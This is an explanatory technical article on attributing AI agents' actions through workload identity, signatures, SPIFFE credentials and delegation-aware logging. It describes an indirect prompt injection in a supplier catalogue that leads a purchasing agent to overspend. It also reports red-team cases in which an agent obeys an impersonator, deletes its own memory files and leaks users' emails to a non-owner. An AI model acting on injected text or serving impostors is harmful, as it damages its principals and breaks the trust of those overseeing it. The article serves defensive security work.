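# Attributing actions to AI agents: workload identity, decentralised identifiers and what they prove

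## What does it mean to attribute an action to an agent?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly consults a language model and acts through tools, such as a browser or a payment service, until a task ends. Attributing an action to an agent means establishing which principal took it and under whose authority. In computer security, a principal is any person, organisation or program that can make statements, hold authority or pass it on. Most technical proposals for attribution rely on cryptographic identities, which are names for programs, backed by secret keys so that other parties can check them. Engineers built many of these identity systems for ordinary software and are now adapting them to agents that buy, book and negotiate for people.

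Ana heads a university laboratory. She tells her assistant agent, A, to reorder ten boxes of pipette tips for €380 and to spend no more than €400. A hands the job to B, the university's purchasing agent. B holds a credential, which is data that lets others check a claim about a principal. Here the claim is that B may place orders of up to €5,000. B deals with C, the sales agent of an outside supplier. Text in C's catalogue leads B to order 100 boxes instead, for €3,800. The supplier checks B's credential, finds it valid and accepts the order.

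The order is €3,400 over Ana's ceiling and €1,200 under B's. Nobody stole a password or forged a certificate, but Ana did not ask for this order, and the university now has ninety boxes too many.

### Five questions about one order

"Who did this?" could mean any of five things here, and each has its own answer.

| Question | Answer in Ana's case |
|---|---|
| Which software acted? | The purchasing program that the university installed as B, with its language model and settings |
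| Which running copy? | The one process that handled Ana's request, among however many copies of B were running that day |
| Who operates it? | The university |
| Under whose authority? | The university's, which lets B spend up to €5,000; Ana's own instruction stopped at €400 |
| What caused it to act as it did? | The passage in the catalogue, a model that followed it, and a spending limit loose enough to let the order through |

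It is easy to confuse a piece of software with a running copy of it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the identities of a model (the trained weights), an agent (a model with a particular configuration and set of tools), a workload (a running piece of software, such as a process or container) and a delegated grant (what someone has authorised the program to do for them). One agent configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. Only one of B's running copies read the catalogue passage while working for Ana, so an investigator who knows only that "B" placed the order does not yet know which copy's logs to open. The confusion is old. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants at a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical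 standards, were still discussing how loosely existing practice separates a piece of software from an instance of it.

The operator is obvious in Ana's case because B carries the university's credential. In other cases, the operator can be the hardest thing to identify. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent attribution" to mean only finding the operator responsible for deploying an agent, and explains that this is difficult because the evidence is split. The party that suffers the harm sees the agent's actions but not the account behind them. The company that hosts the language model has logs tied to an account but does not see what the agent did outside its systems. The paper's example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous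 activity in one of its own evaluations. No one knew whose agent it was until the two investigations were connected.

None of the four kinds of identity that Otsuka and colleagues list covers cause, and it is hard to see how one could. A credential describes a program or a grant before the program acts, but the reason for the hundred boxes depends on what B read and what its model produced in reply. Credentials and signatures can therefore give good evidence about the software, the running copy, the operator and the authority, though much better for some of these than for others, and almost no evidence about the cause.

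### Authentication, authorisation, attribution, accountability

Authentication means checking that a party is who or what it claims to be. The supplier authenticates B when it confirms that the sender of the order controls B's key.

Authorisation is deciding whether that party may do what it asks to do. The supplier treats the order as authorised because €3,800 is within B's €5,000 limit.

Attribution usually happens after the action. When the delivery arrives, the university's auditor traces the invoice back to B, and then to the grant B used and the request it was handling.

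A principal is accountable for an action if someone can make it explain, correct or pay for that action. The university is accountable if the supplier can make it pay the €3,420 for the ninety surplus boxes, and the supplier is accountable if the university can make it take them back.

None of these guarantees the next. Flanagan observes that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. A service can also establish that an agent has authority without learning which person granted it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that AI agents are not legal entities, so a human or a corporation has to be accountable for an agent's actions.

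### What a signature proves

The evidence in these systems depends on a few cryptographic tools. The simplest is the hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The hash function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, while changing "10 boxes" to "100 boxes" gives one that looks unrelated. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for the data itself.

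A key pair is two mathematically related numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. A digital signature is a number that the owner computes from a document's hash and the private key, and that anyone can check with the public key. In an example with tiny numbers, B's private key is 7 and its public key is 3. Both sides calculate "modulo 33", which means they keep only the remainder after dividing by 33.

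1. B writes out the order as an exact sequence of bytes: buyer, product, 100 boxes, €3,800, date, order number.
2. B hashes those bytes. A real hash would be enormous; suppose that this one is 8.
3. B raises the hash to the power of its private key. 8⁷ is 2,097,152, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. The signature is 2.
4. B sends the supplier the order and the signature.
5. The supplier hashes the order it received and gets 8. Separately, it raises the signature to the power of B's public key: 2³ = 8. The two results match, and the supplier accepts the signature.

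If someone had changed the order in transit, the supplier would have computed a different hash, such as 19, which would not match 8. This example is a simplified version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes. Real RSA also pads the hash before signing it, and newer schemes use different mathematics. The modulus here is 33, so anyone can find its factors, 3 and 11, and use them to work out the private key. A typical real modulus has more than 600 digits.

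At this point, the supplier has proved that a holder of the private key signed these bytes. This rules out alteration in transit and forgery by anyone without the key. But the signature would also be valid if a thief had copied B's key, if B's program had a fault, or if Ana had wanted ten boxes. Whether a series of valid signatures can show that she authorised the order is a harder question that needs a separate argument.

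People who describe such systems tend to claim more than the signature check proves. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on China's national agent-identity layer, usefully divides accountability into a link from the action to the agent and a link from the agent to the person behind it. It then describes a signed record as "non-repudiable evidence" that a given agent performed an action. That conclusion follows from the signature check only if the public key belongs to that agent and nobody else could use the private key.

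Certificates address the first of these additions. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer with its own private key, that a certain public key belongs to the holder of a certain name. The supplier checks the issuer's signature just as it checked B's, using an issuer's key that it already trusts. The supplier therefore still has to trust the issuer, and issuers can be unreliable. Chan and colleagues recall TRUSTe, a firm that certified the privacy policies of websites and often made no checks at all; an earlier study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Ways to organise names, keys and issuers include SPIFFE, a set of standards for giving running programs short-lived credentials, and decentralised identifiers, which lead to a document listing the public keys that control them.

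The second addition, that nobody else could use the key, depends partly on how the key is stored and partly on what the agent has to show. A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever holds it, like a cinema ticket. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the IETF, describes how an attacker might find such a token in a log file or a crash dump and use it for a new transaction with a larger amount. Partly for this reason, the draft calls static API keys, the long fixed strings that many programs present to online services, an "antipattern" for agent identity. The alternative is proof of possession. The credential names a public key, and the agent must sign something fresh with the matching private key each time, so a thief can't use a copy of the credential alone. A thief who copies a whole signed request could still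 send it again, so designers add expiry times, unique numbers and the name of the intended recipient. Bearer tokens are still common enough that NIST (2026), the US standards institute, issued final guidelines in September on protecting tokens from misuse.

### Prompt injection

None of these precautions would have protected Ana's order, which went wrong because of prompt injection. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow instructions its principal did not give. Someone may type this text to the agent (direct injection), or the agent may fetch it as part of other material while it works (indirect injection), as happened with C's catalogue.

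In the loop that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the program gives the language model its available context, which can include the user's request, the standing instructions and the results from earlier tools. The model's output then determines which tool the program uses next. Injection works because Ana's "ten boxes" and the supplier's product description both reach the model as text in that context, and the model cannot reliably tell an order from a description worded like one. Small changes to a web page can hide the injected passage from people. The passage need not be malicious, since a careless copywriter's "purchasing systems should order by the hundred" might have the same effect.

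The same draft forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, so that an injection cannot make the model disclose them. This sensible rule protects B's key, but whoever wrote the catalogue passage did not need the key, because B's own program signs whatever order the model chooses. The software, the running copy, the certificate and the spending limit were all as they should have been. The catalogue passage was content, and Otsuka and colleagues say that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content".

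### Where the idea of identifiers for AI systems came from

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave the proposal its current form. It proposed an identifier for each instance of an AI system, roughly each chat session, much as each aircraft has a tail number that can be used to look up its maintenance and incident history. The ID would contain the identifier and other information, such as documentation of the system, past incidents, and links to any instance that created this one or that it created. In one scenario, a user's agent creates sub-agents to make scam calls, the telephone company records their IDs, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The paper says that IDs would probably save time in such a case, but not make an otherwise impossible investigation possible. It also warns that an attacker might attach someone else's ID to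 an agent, that an innocent user could then be accused, and that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive.

Chan and colleagues (2025) include attribution in a larger plan for "agent infrastructure", the shared systems outside an agent that shape how it deals with others. They divide attribution into three parts: binding an agent or its actions to a legal identity, certifying facts about the agent, and giving the agent an ID. They compare binding to a licence plate, which connects a car to a driver through a registry without displaying the driver's name.

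Standards bodies have since taken up the problem, mostly by reusing their earlier work. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) outlines a possible NIST project to apply existing identity standards, including SPIFFE, to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public separate questions about identification, authentication, authorisation, non-repudiation and prompt injection, and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST concluded from the responses that many of the challenges were decades-old problems in identity management. The concept paper limits the first effort to agents inside an enterprise and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. That scope would include A and B but might well exclude C, the outside party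 in Ana's case.

At the IETF, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues treats an agent as a workload and describes how to combine existing standards instead of inventing a protocol. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, adapts this framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer, and gives each agent an opaque identifier that the platform never reassigns. By December the IETF's workload identity group had taken on the framework. The framework has competitors, and *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) sorts through the rival proposals for authorising agents, including two that were developed independently and are both called AAuth.

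## Why are names, shared keys and ordinary logs not enough?

The university already holds some evidence about Ana's order. The agents' messages have names on them, B logged in to the supplier's shop with a key, and the servers along the way kept logs. This evidence is not enough to show which agent acted and for whom, because anyone can copy a name, several agents can use one key, and even an accurate log may not settle the question. The identity standards now in draft are needed mainly for this reason.

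### Copied names

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty AI researchers tried to break a small group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They had email accounts, a command line and access to the chat service Discord, and each had an owner who had set it up.

One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher changed the display name on their own account to "Chris" and asked Ash for privileged actions. In the channel where Ash and this researcher had already been talking, Ash refused because the account's permanent Discord user ID was not Chris's. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier exchange and relied on the display name and the tone of the messages. Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records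 of conversations with people, and let the impostor rename it and reassign administrative access.

The impostor's user ID was the same in both channels, so Ash could have detected the impostor again by checking it, but did not. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions. That would help on Discord, but not when the same agent gets an email signed "Chris".

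Other researchers succeeded without posing as anyone. One of them, who did not own Ash, invented an urgent deadline and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine unrelated emails. Even perfect proof of his identity would have made no difference, because Ash did not check whether he had any right to the emails.

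Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they happen, and they also report attempts that failed. The agents had few restrictions and ran on models from early 2026. Newer models may be more careful, but a display name will not give them any better evidence of identity.

If a platform leaks an agent's keys, an impostor can act as that agent without having to fool it. In January 2026 the security company Wiz examined Moltbook, a discussion site intended only for AI agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a database that anyone on the internet could read and change. It contained API tokens for about 1.5 million agents, and each token let its holder post and send messages as that agent. Wiz confirmed that it could change the database by editing a live post. Moltbook's maintainers closed the last hole a little over three hours after Wiz first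 contacted them, and Wiz reports no malicious use. But while the database was open, a post under an agent's name didn't prove that the agent had written it.

Even without the leak, names on Moltbook were poor evidence of who or what was behind an account. The site had no way to check that an "agent" was a program, and its 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* says that weak verification and poor handling of keys together make "impersonation scalable and identities ambiguous".

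### Shared keys and borrowed logins

Even a key that hasn't leaked may not identify the program that used it. Suppose the university has one account with the supplier, and its technicians have put the account's key into B, the chemistry department's agent and an old script that reorders gloves. The supplier's log accurately records an order for 100 boxes made with the university's key, but any of the three programs could have placed it. If the university cancels the key to stop the program responsible, it also stops the other two from ordering.

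Using a person's login is worse. If A places the order with Ana's user token, the log records that Ana ordered 100 boxes and doesn't include A. Security engineers call this impersonation, even when Ana agrees to it. Tokens that name both the user and the agent avoid the problem, but the service has to support them.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes the related problem of "shadow agents", which staff set up without registering them. When one of these agents uses a shared key, the services it calls may receive only that key as identification, so nobody can attribute the action to the agent.

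*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), a survey report from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, finds that agents "often borrow human or shared identities". In a survey that the Alliance ran with the identity company Strata, 44% of respondents said they used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 43% said the same of usernames and passwords. Because these figures combine current use with plans, they don't show how many respondents already used either method.

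Firmer counts exist for one kind of software, the MCP server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common way of connecting agents to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, for example to search a company's files. The agent's software usually logs in to the server, and the server logs in to the service that does the work. The main alternative to a static key for either login is OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password.

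*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a blog post by the security company Astrix, is the source of the widely repeated figures that 53% of MCP servers rely on static keys and 8.5% use OAuth. Skverer's team collected the README files of 5,205 code repositories and had a language model classify the credentials they mentioned. The model classified 26.4% of servers as "unknown". The team found that about 30% of the repositories it downloaded did not contain a real server, so the percentages probably rest on fewer than 5,200 servers. Astrix sells a product for this problem and released a free tool in the same post.

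Two newer counts were made by contacting live servers instead of reading their documentation. They appear in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026).

| Count | Sample | Which login | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer, October 2025 | README files from 5,205 repositories | Server to the service behind it | 53% static keys or tokens, 8.5% OAuth |
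| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live servers | Agent's software to the server | 29% static keys or tokens, 30% OAuth, 41% no login at all |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 414 live servers | Agent's software to the server | 92% without OAuth |

The first two rows concern different logins, so they don't show that OAuth rose from 8.5% to 30%. The two newer counts concern the same login but disagree widely, probably because the servers were found in different ways. The population of servers also changes fast, and 41.6% of those that Padilla confirmed in one run had disappeared three days later.

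All three counts leave out how many agents use the same key, which is the number that matters most for attribution. A static key that only one agent holds identifies that agent quite well until someone steals it. Using OAuth doesn't guarantee security either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one security flaw in every one.

Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many services behind MCP tools do not support OAuth, so the tools have to ask users for a long-lived API key.

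### Accurate logs that fit two stories

Even if every agent has its own key, nobody has stolen one, and the logs are complete and accurate, the logs can still fail to show whose task an action belonged to. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove this in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*.

Their argument needs a few definitions:

- *E* is the set of recorded events, such as "read this file" or "post this message".
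- Causal links connect an event to the events it led to. Many systems record them by giving a request and everything that follows from it the same trace number.
- Attributes are the other details in each log entry: who acted, what they did, to what, when, and whether it worked.
- *D* is the set of delegations. A delegation here is a grant of authority from a user or service to an agent, and it can outlast any single run of the program.
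- *R* is the relation that pairs each event with the delegation it happened under. Ordinary logs do not record it.

In the paper's example, one agent works under two delegations, d1 and d2, at the same time. The agent uses Drive for files, Slack for messages and Confluence for shared notes. The log contains six events in two traces, and the last two columns show two ways to assign the events.

| Event | Action | Trace | Assigned by trace | Assigned by job |
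|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Read a file in Drive | A | d1 | d1 |
| e2 | Read a message in Slack | B | d2 | d1 |
| e3 | Read another file in Drive | A | d1 | d2 |
| e4 | Read a page in Confluence | B | d2 | d2 |
| e5 | Post a message in Slack | B | d2 | d1 |
| e6 | Write a file in Drive | A | d1 | d2 |

The same log fits two plausible accounts of who authorised the Slack message. If each trace belongs to one delegation, d1 was a job in Drive to read two files and write a third, and the Slack message was part of d2. But d1 may have been a request to read a file and a message and post a summary in Slack, while d2 was a request to turn a file and a page of notes into a new file.

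Mishra and Sharad contrast the split by trace with a split by tool, which separates Drive events from all others. For these six events, the two splits are the same because all the Drive events are in trace A. The split by job is a real alternative, and their general proof allows it.

That proof treats logging as a function *F*, which takes everything that is true about a run and returns what the log keeps:

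*F*(*E*, links, attributes, *D*, *R*) = (*E*, links, attributes)

1. Take any log with at least two events, and two delegations, d1 and d2.
2. Choose some of the events, but not all of them. Assign these to d1 and the rest to d2. This gives one possible relation *R*.
3. Make a different choice and do the same. This gives another relation, *R*′.
4. *R* and *R*′ are different, but *F* returns the same log for both, because *R* has no effect on its output.
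5. So no method that starts from the log alone can always recover the true relation.

For six events, there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 possible choices at the second step.

The result is nearly true by definition, since a log can't be used to recover something it leaves out. It is useful because it makes explicit that the proof works only if no recorded attribute encodes the delegation. Once each entry carries a delegation number, *R* affects the log and step 4 fails. Investigators can also often rule out many of the 62 assignments, because an event cannot belong to a grant issued after it happened. The proposition shows that ordinary logs are not enough to settle the question in general, though a particular log may be.

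Suppose Marek, who heads a larger laboratory, had also asked B for 100 boxes of the same tips that morning. B's log shows both requests, several visits to the catalogue and one order for 100 boxes, but not which request led to the order. B may have correctly filled Marek's request and not yet ordered Ana's ten boxes, or it may have ordered ninety boxes too many for Ana.

### What the log would have to record

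Mishra and Sharad derive four requirements for logs that can answer the question:

1. Every event carries a lasting delegation number.
2. The log keeps authority separate from causation. One delegation may cover several traces, and one trace may contain events from several delegations.
3. The log records when one delegation comes from another. When A hands Ana's job to B, B's delegation points back to A's, so that a search for Ana's request finds the order too.
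4. Different tools describe actions and resources in the same terms, starting with four verbs: read, write, share and invoke.

Putting a session number on every event is simpler but only partly meets this need. A and B run as separate programs, so one request from Ana produces at least two sessions, and there may be a third if B fails and tries again. A plain session number does not show that B's session came from A's, so someone still has to guess which sessions belong together.

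If agents could fill in the delegation number themselves, a compromised agent could attribute its actions to someone else's task. Mishra and Sharad therefore put a gateway between the agents and their tools. The gateway issues each number and ties it to a user or service whose identity it has checked. In a small test, this increased the average log entry from 341 to 588 bytes and added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. The log doesn't include actions that bypass the gateway.

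Mishra and Sharad also measured how well investigators would do without the number, using artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Grouping events by trace recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events in a workflow with parallel searches and 4% in one with many retries. A typical delegation had broken into 35 unconnected pieces in the first workflow and 55 in the second. In a third workflow, with several cooperating agents, the median was 100%, but only because the simulation happened to give each delegation one connected trace.

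Grouping events by time did much better on this measure, with a median of 100% in all three workflows. But the measure doesn't penalise a method for including events that belong to someone else, so putting the whole log into one group would also score 100%. The gateway's perfect score follows from its design, because it records which events belong together. The experiment is good evidence that traces can fail badly, but it can't show how often they fail in real companies.

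A delegation number, like a credential, gives no evidence of what caused an action. Mishra and Sharad count an action caused by prompt injection under whichever delegation was active at the time, so the 100 boxes would appear under Ana's request.

### The attribution gap

Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that pass authentication but that nobody can trace to a task a human authorised. They consider such a call more dangerous than one with no authentication, because its valid credential, known program and successful formal checks make it look legitimate. B's order falls into this gap if the supplier's log has only a shared key and B's log could fit either Ana or Marek. Ana's delegation number on the order would take it out of the gap, even though she asked for ten boxes.

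Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which 28% of organisations said they could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this kind of accountability. That seems too strong, because the survey counted organisations, not deployments or calls, and an organisation that can trace every action in its main systems but not in one test system would also fall outside the 28%.

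### When one operator runs every agent

Surapani and colleagues compared seven requirements with ten families of mechanisms and judged that existing mechanisms serve attribution well within a single organisation. Attribution is much harder between organisations, because each can check only its own part of the chain.

Within that boundary, the method can be quite simple. The university could give each agent its own key, put all requests in one queue that numbers them, and have the queue's software write the number beside every order. The condition of Mishra and Sharad's proof would then no longer hold, and an auditor could look up the number and find Ana or Marek without a signed chain of grants. For a single researcher with one agent, even a static key may be enough, since it can point to only one person. Zhou and colleagues note that static keys are common in single-user deployments.

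This works as long as everyone who relies on the records trusts the university to keep them. The supplier cannot see the queue, so in a dispute over the 100 boxes it would have to rely on the university's explanation of what the numbers mean. The queue also has to verify that the program asking for the next job is B, and not another program that has obtained B's key.

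## How does a running program prove what it is?

The university's queue should hand Ana's job only to B. B could identify itself with a private key, but whoever gives B that key first needs a way to tell B from every other program that might ask for it. Engineers call this the bootstrapping problem. Protecting the key with a second secret doesn't solve it, because whoever gives B that secret also has to identify B first.

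B usually proves what it is with a key that a technician has pasted into its configuration file. That works for a program that stays on one machine for years. But modern hosting systems may start and stop copies of B many times a day on different machines, and the key then ends up in every copy and backup.

SPIFFE avoids the pasted key by relying on what a computer already records about the programs it runs. The operating system started B's process, so it has a record of the process's user account and the file it came from, and B can't easily falsify either. SPIFFE standardises the names, the credentials and the interface through which programs collect them. SPIRE is software that implements these standards, and SPIFFE's maintainers describe it as a reference implementation. SPIFFE is a graduated project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source software for data centres.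 The standards' examples are ordinary services such as databases and web servers.

### Trust domains and names

A trust domain is the set of workloads whose identities one authority issues. It can cover a whole organisation, one department, or a single environment such as a test system. If the university calls its trust domain `university.example`, B's identifier might be:

`spiffe://university.example/ns/purchasing/sa/agent-b`

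The part after the trust domain is the path. This one follows a convention for Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many machines. In that convention, "ns" introduces a namespace (a group of programs) and "sa" introduces a service account (the account a program runs under). SPIFFE lets the administrator decide what the path means, and the administrator could instead use a random string and keep the details in a separate register. The word "purchasing" in B's name is therefore not evidence that B buys anything.

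Nobody registers trust domains centrally, so a stranger could set up a SPIFFE system and call it `university.example` too. But the stranger would sign credentials with different keys, so those credentials would fail a check against the university's keys.

The SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document, or SVID, is a credential that contains the workload's identifier, the authority's signature and, in most forms, the workload's public key. SPIFFE's *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone* compares it to a passport, which must be hard to forge and must belong to the person who presents it.

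### How B gets its credential

SPIRE consists of a server, which holds the trust domain's signing key, and a helper program on each machine. SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", although it has no language model. Before B can receive anything, an administrator has to write a registration entry, which links the properties of a process to an identifier. The values in this sample entry are illustrative.

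| Part of the entry | Sample value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `spiffe://university.example/ns/purchasing/sa/agent-b` | The name B will receive |
| Parent | `spiffe://university.example/node/17` | The machine on which B may run |
| Selectors | namespace `purchasing`; service account `agent-b`; program image with hash `41c9…` | The properties a process must have, all of them at once |
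| Lifetime | 1 hour | How long each certificate lasts |

B then gets its credential as follows:

1. The machine starts, and its helper sends the SPIRE server evidence of which machine it is. This is machine attestation. A cloud provider can supply a signed document that names the machine, or a security chip can sign a challenge with a key that never leaves the chip. The server checks the evidence and gives the helper a credential of its own.
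2. The server sends the helper the registration entries for machine 17. For B's entry, the helper creates a key pair and asks the server to sign a certificate for the public key.
3. B starts and connects to the Workload API, an interface that only programs on the same machine can reach. B sends no password or token. SPIFFE forbids the interface from asking for one, because B would then need a secret before it could get its first secret.
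4. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the connection, and asks Kubernetes for that process's namespace, service account and program image. This is process attestation.
5. The helper compares the answers with the selectors. If all three match, it gives B the certificate, the private key and the trust bundle, which is the set of public keys that B needs for checking other workloads in the domain. If they do not match, it refuses.
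6. B keeps the connection open. Halfway through the certificate's hour, the helper sends a new certificate with a new key pair.

Suppose B receives its first certificate at 09:00. Ana's request arrives at 09:20, and B switches to a new certificate at 09:30, half an hour before the old one expires. Each message from the helper contains B's complete current set of identities, so B should stop using any identity that is missing from the latest message.

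Nobody had to type a secret into B, but attestation still depends on trusting the cloud provider's signature or the chip, together with the operating system and the administrator's entry. SPIRE can also attest a machine using an initial secret, a token that a technician copies onto it and that works only once.

### What an SVID rests on

A program that accepts B's certificate has good evidence only that the university's authority issued this key for a process that matched the entry for `agent-b` at the time. Anyone who controls the SPIRE server can make that claim false, because the server can issue a certificate in B's name to any program.

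Anyone with full control of machine 17 can also impersonate B. They could copy B's private key from memory, or alter the operating system so that it reports false properties to the helper. Kasselman and colleagues note that security chips and other isolated storage make keys harder to copy, but do not require such hardware. Even if nobody can copy the key, an intruder on the machine may be able to misuse it by getting signatures from the chip.

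The registration entry is the easiest of these to get wrong. If the administrator had listed only a user account as B's selector, and the old script that reorders gloves ran under the same account, the script would also receive B's identity. Every certificate would be genuine, but the supplier couldn't tell the two programs apart, just as when they shared an API key.

SPIFFE also warns that a statement in an SVID is generally true when the authority issues it but may no longer be true when someone relies on it. If the administrator deletes B's entry at 09:35, the helper can tell B to stop using the certificate issued at 09:30. But a thief who has copied the certificate and its key can keep using them until the certificate expires at 10:30, unless the other side checks a list of revoked certificates. For the same reason, SPIFFE advises administrators to be careful about putting facts that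 may change, such as roles and access policies, into an SVID. B's €5,000 limit fits better in a separate credential that the university can change without waiting for B's certificates to expire.

### Certificates and tokens

SPIFFE defines three forms of SVID. An *X509-SVID* uses X.509, the certificate format that secure websites use. A *JWT-SVID* uses a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed text with named fields. A *WIT-SVID* uses a Workload Identity Token (WIT), a kind of JWT that also contains the workload's public key.

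| | X.509 | JWT | WIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the workload prove it has a private key? | Yes, when it opens a connection | No, this is a bearer token | Yes, normally with each request |
| Does the credential name its recipient? | No | Yes | No, the separate proof can do so |
| Typical lifetime | Minutes to hours | Seconds to a few minutes | Minutes to hours |
| Support in the Workload API | Required | Required | Optional, and still marked "incubating" |

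Under SPIFFE, an X.509 certificate must contain exactly one SPIFFE identifier, and programs must reject a certificate with more than one. SPIFFE sets this limit because several names in one certificate would complicate auditing and decisions about access.

The JWT form is the weakest for attribution. Suppose A gets a token that names both B and the university's print service as recipients, and uses it to order a poster. The print service then holds a working token with A's name on it, which it can send to B to ask for pipette tips, and B's log will show a request from A. SPIFFE therefore strongly recommends one recipient per token and a short lifetime. These limits reduce the risk, but anyone who intercepts a token on its way to B can still use it with B until it expires.

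SPIFFE recommends X.509 certificates whenever possible, though a JWT may be the only choice when a proxy sits between two workloads. A WIT is meant for the same situation but is much harder to misuse, because a recipient must refuse it unless the sender also proves possession of the private key. Workloads must not send a WIT where bearer tokens usually go in a web request, because an older service might accept it there without asking for that proof.

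A WIT can also carry a unique number. If both the issuer and the recipient log it, an auditor can trace a request back to when the WIT was issued. However, identical copies of a program on one machine may share a WIT.

### When A calls B

TLS is the protocol that protects secure websites. Normally, only the website shows a certificate. In mutual TLS, both sides do. When A passes Ana's job to B, the exchange runs roughly like this:

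1. A and B exchange fresh random values, from which both calculate the same secret keys for this connection.
2. B sends its certificate and signs a hash of the exchange so far with its private key.
3. A checks B's signature with the public key in the certificate, and checks the certificate with the university's trust bundle. It also checks the expiry time and that the name is the one it expects for B.
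4. A sends its own certificate and signature, and B makes the same checks.
5. A sends the request for ten boxes over the encrypted connection.

B now has strong evidence that the request came from a program holding A's private key. B can apply its own rules, for example that only assistant agents may request purchases.

B cannot easily pass this evidence on to anyone else. The signatures cover the opening of the connection, not the words "ten boxes". After that, A and B protect their messages with secret keys that they both hold. B could therefore have made up any message that its record attributes to A, so an auditor who reads the record has to trust B.

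Proxies cause a different problem. If the university runs several copies of B, it may put a load balancer in front of them to share out the work. The load balancer is a proxy that often has to read each request to decide where to send it, so it ends A's connection and opens a new one to B. B therefore receives the proxy's certificate instead of A's. The proxy can add a line stating that the request came from A, but B has to trust the proxy, which could also change 10 to 100 in the request.

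### Signing each request

A workload can solve the proxy problem by signing something that travels with the request. The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is writing standards for two ways to do this. In both, the workload sends its Workload Identity Token (WIT) and signs with the matching private key.

The first is the Workload Proof Token, a small signed token that A creates for the occasion. For Ana's request it might contain these illustrative values:

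| Field | Value | What B checks |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | B's ordering address | The token was meant for B |
| Expiry | 09:20:30 | The token is still fresh |
| Token number | `7f3a…` | B has not accepted this token before |
| Hash of the WIT | `c05e…` | The proof belongs to this identity token |

B checks the WIT with the university's trust bundle, then uses A's public key from the WIT to check the proof. Someone who copied both tokens from a log could use them only with B and only for a few seconds, or not at all if B records the numbers it has already accepted. The proof can also include hashes of other tokens, such as a token that describes the transaction. But the four fields above do not cover the body of the request, so a proxy could change the number of boxes without invalidating the proof.

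The other method, HTTP Message Signatures, covers the request itself. HTTP is the protocol that carries web requests. Under the WIMSE rules, as Kasselman and colleagues describe them, A signs the WIT along with parts of the request, such as its method, its target and a hash of its content. If a proxy changes 10 to 100, the hash no longer matches the content and B can reject the request. B has to make the comparison because, according to SPIFFE's guidance on WITs, including a detail in a proof serves no purpose if the recipient never compares it with the request.

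Proxies sometimes have good reasons to alter a request. To allow for this, the WIMSE group's draft on message signatures now puts the intended recipient into the signature's own parameters, so that the signature survives when a proxy rewrites the address, according to the minutes of the July 2026 IETF meeting. An attacker could also take a reply that B really signed, such as "order placed", and attach it to a different request. To prevent this, the draft now has B copy a one-time value from the request into the signature on its reply. The IETF mailing list (2026) shows that the group was still discussing the draft in early September, during the final round of comments before a group approves a draft.

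Unlike mutual TLS alone, signed requests also leave evidence that others can check later. If B keeps A's signed request for ten boxes and the supplier keeps B's signed order for 100, an auditor can verify both with the university's public keys and compare them. Assuming nobody misused either signing key, the number changed after B received the request and before B signed the order.

### Agents as workloads

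The draft by Kasselman and colleagues applies all of this to AI agents. It calls its model the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which is a set of functions and not a product. The functions form layers:

| Layer, from the bottom | In B's case |
|---|---|
| Identifier | B's SPIFFE name |
| Credentials | B's SVID |
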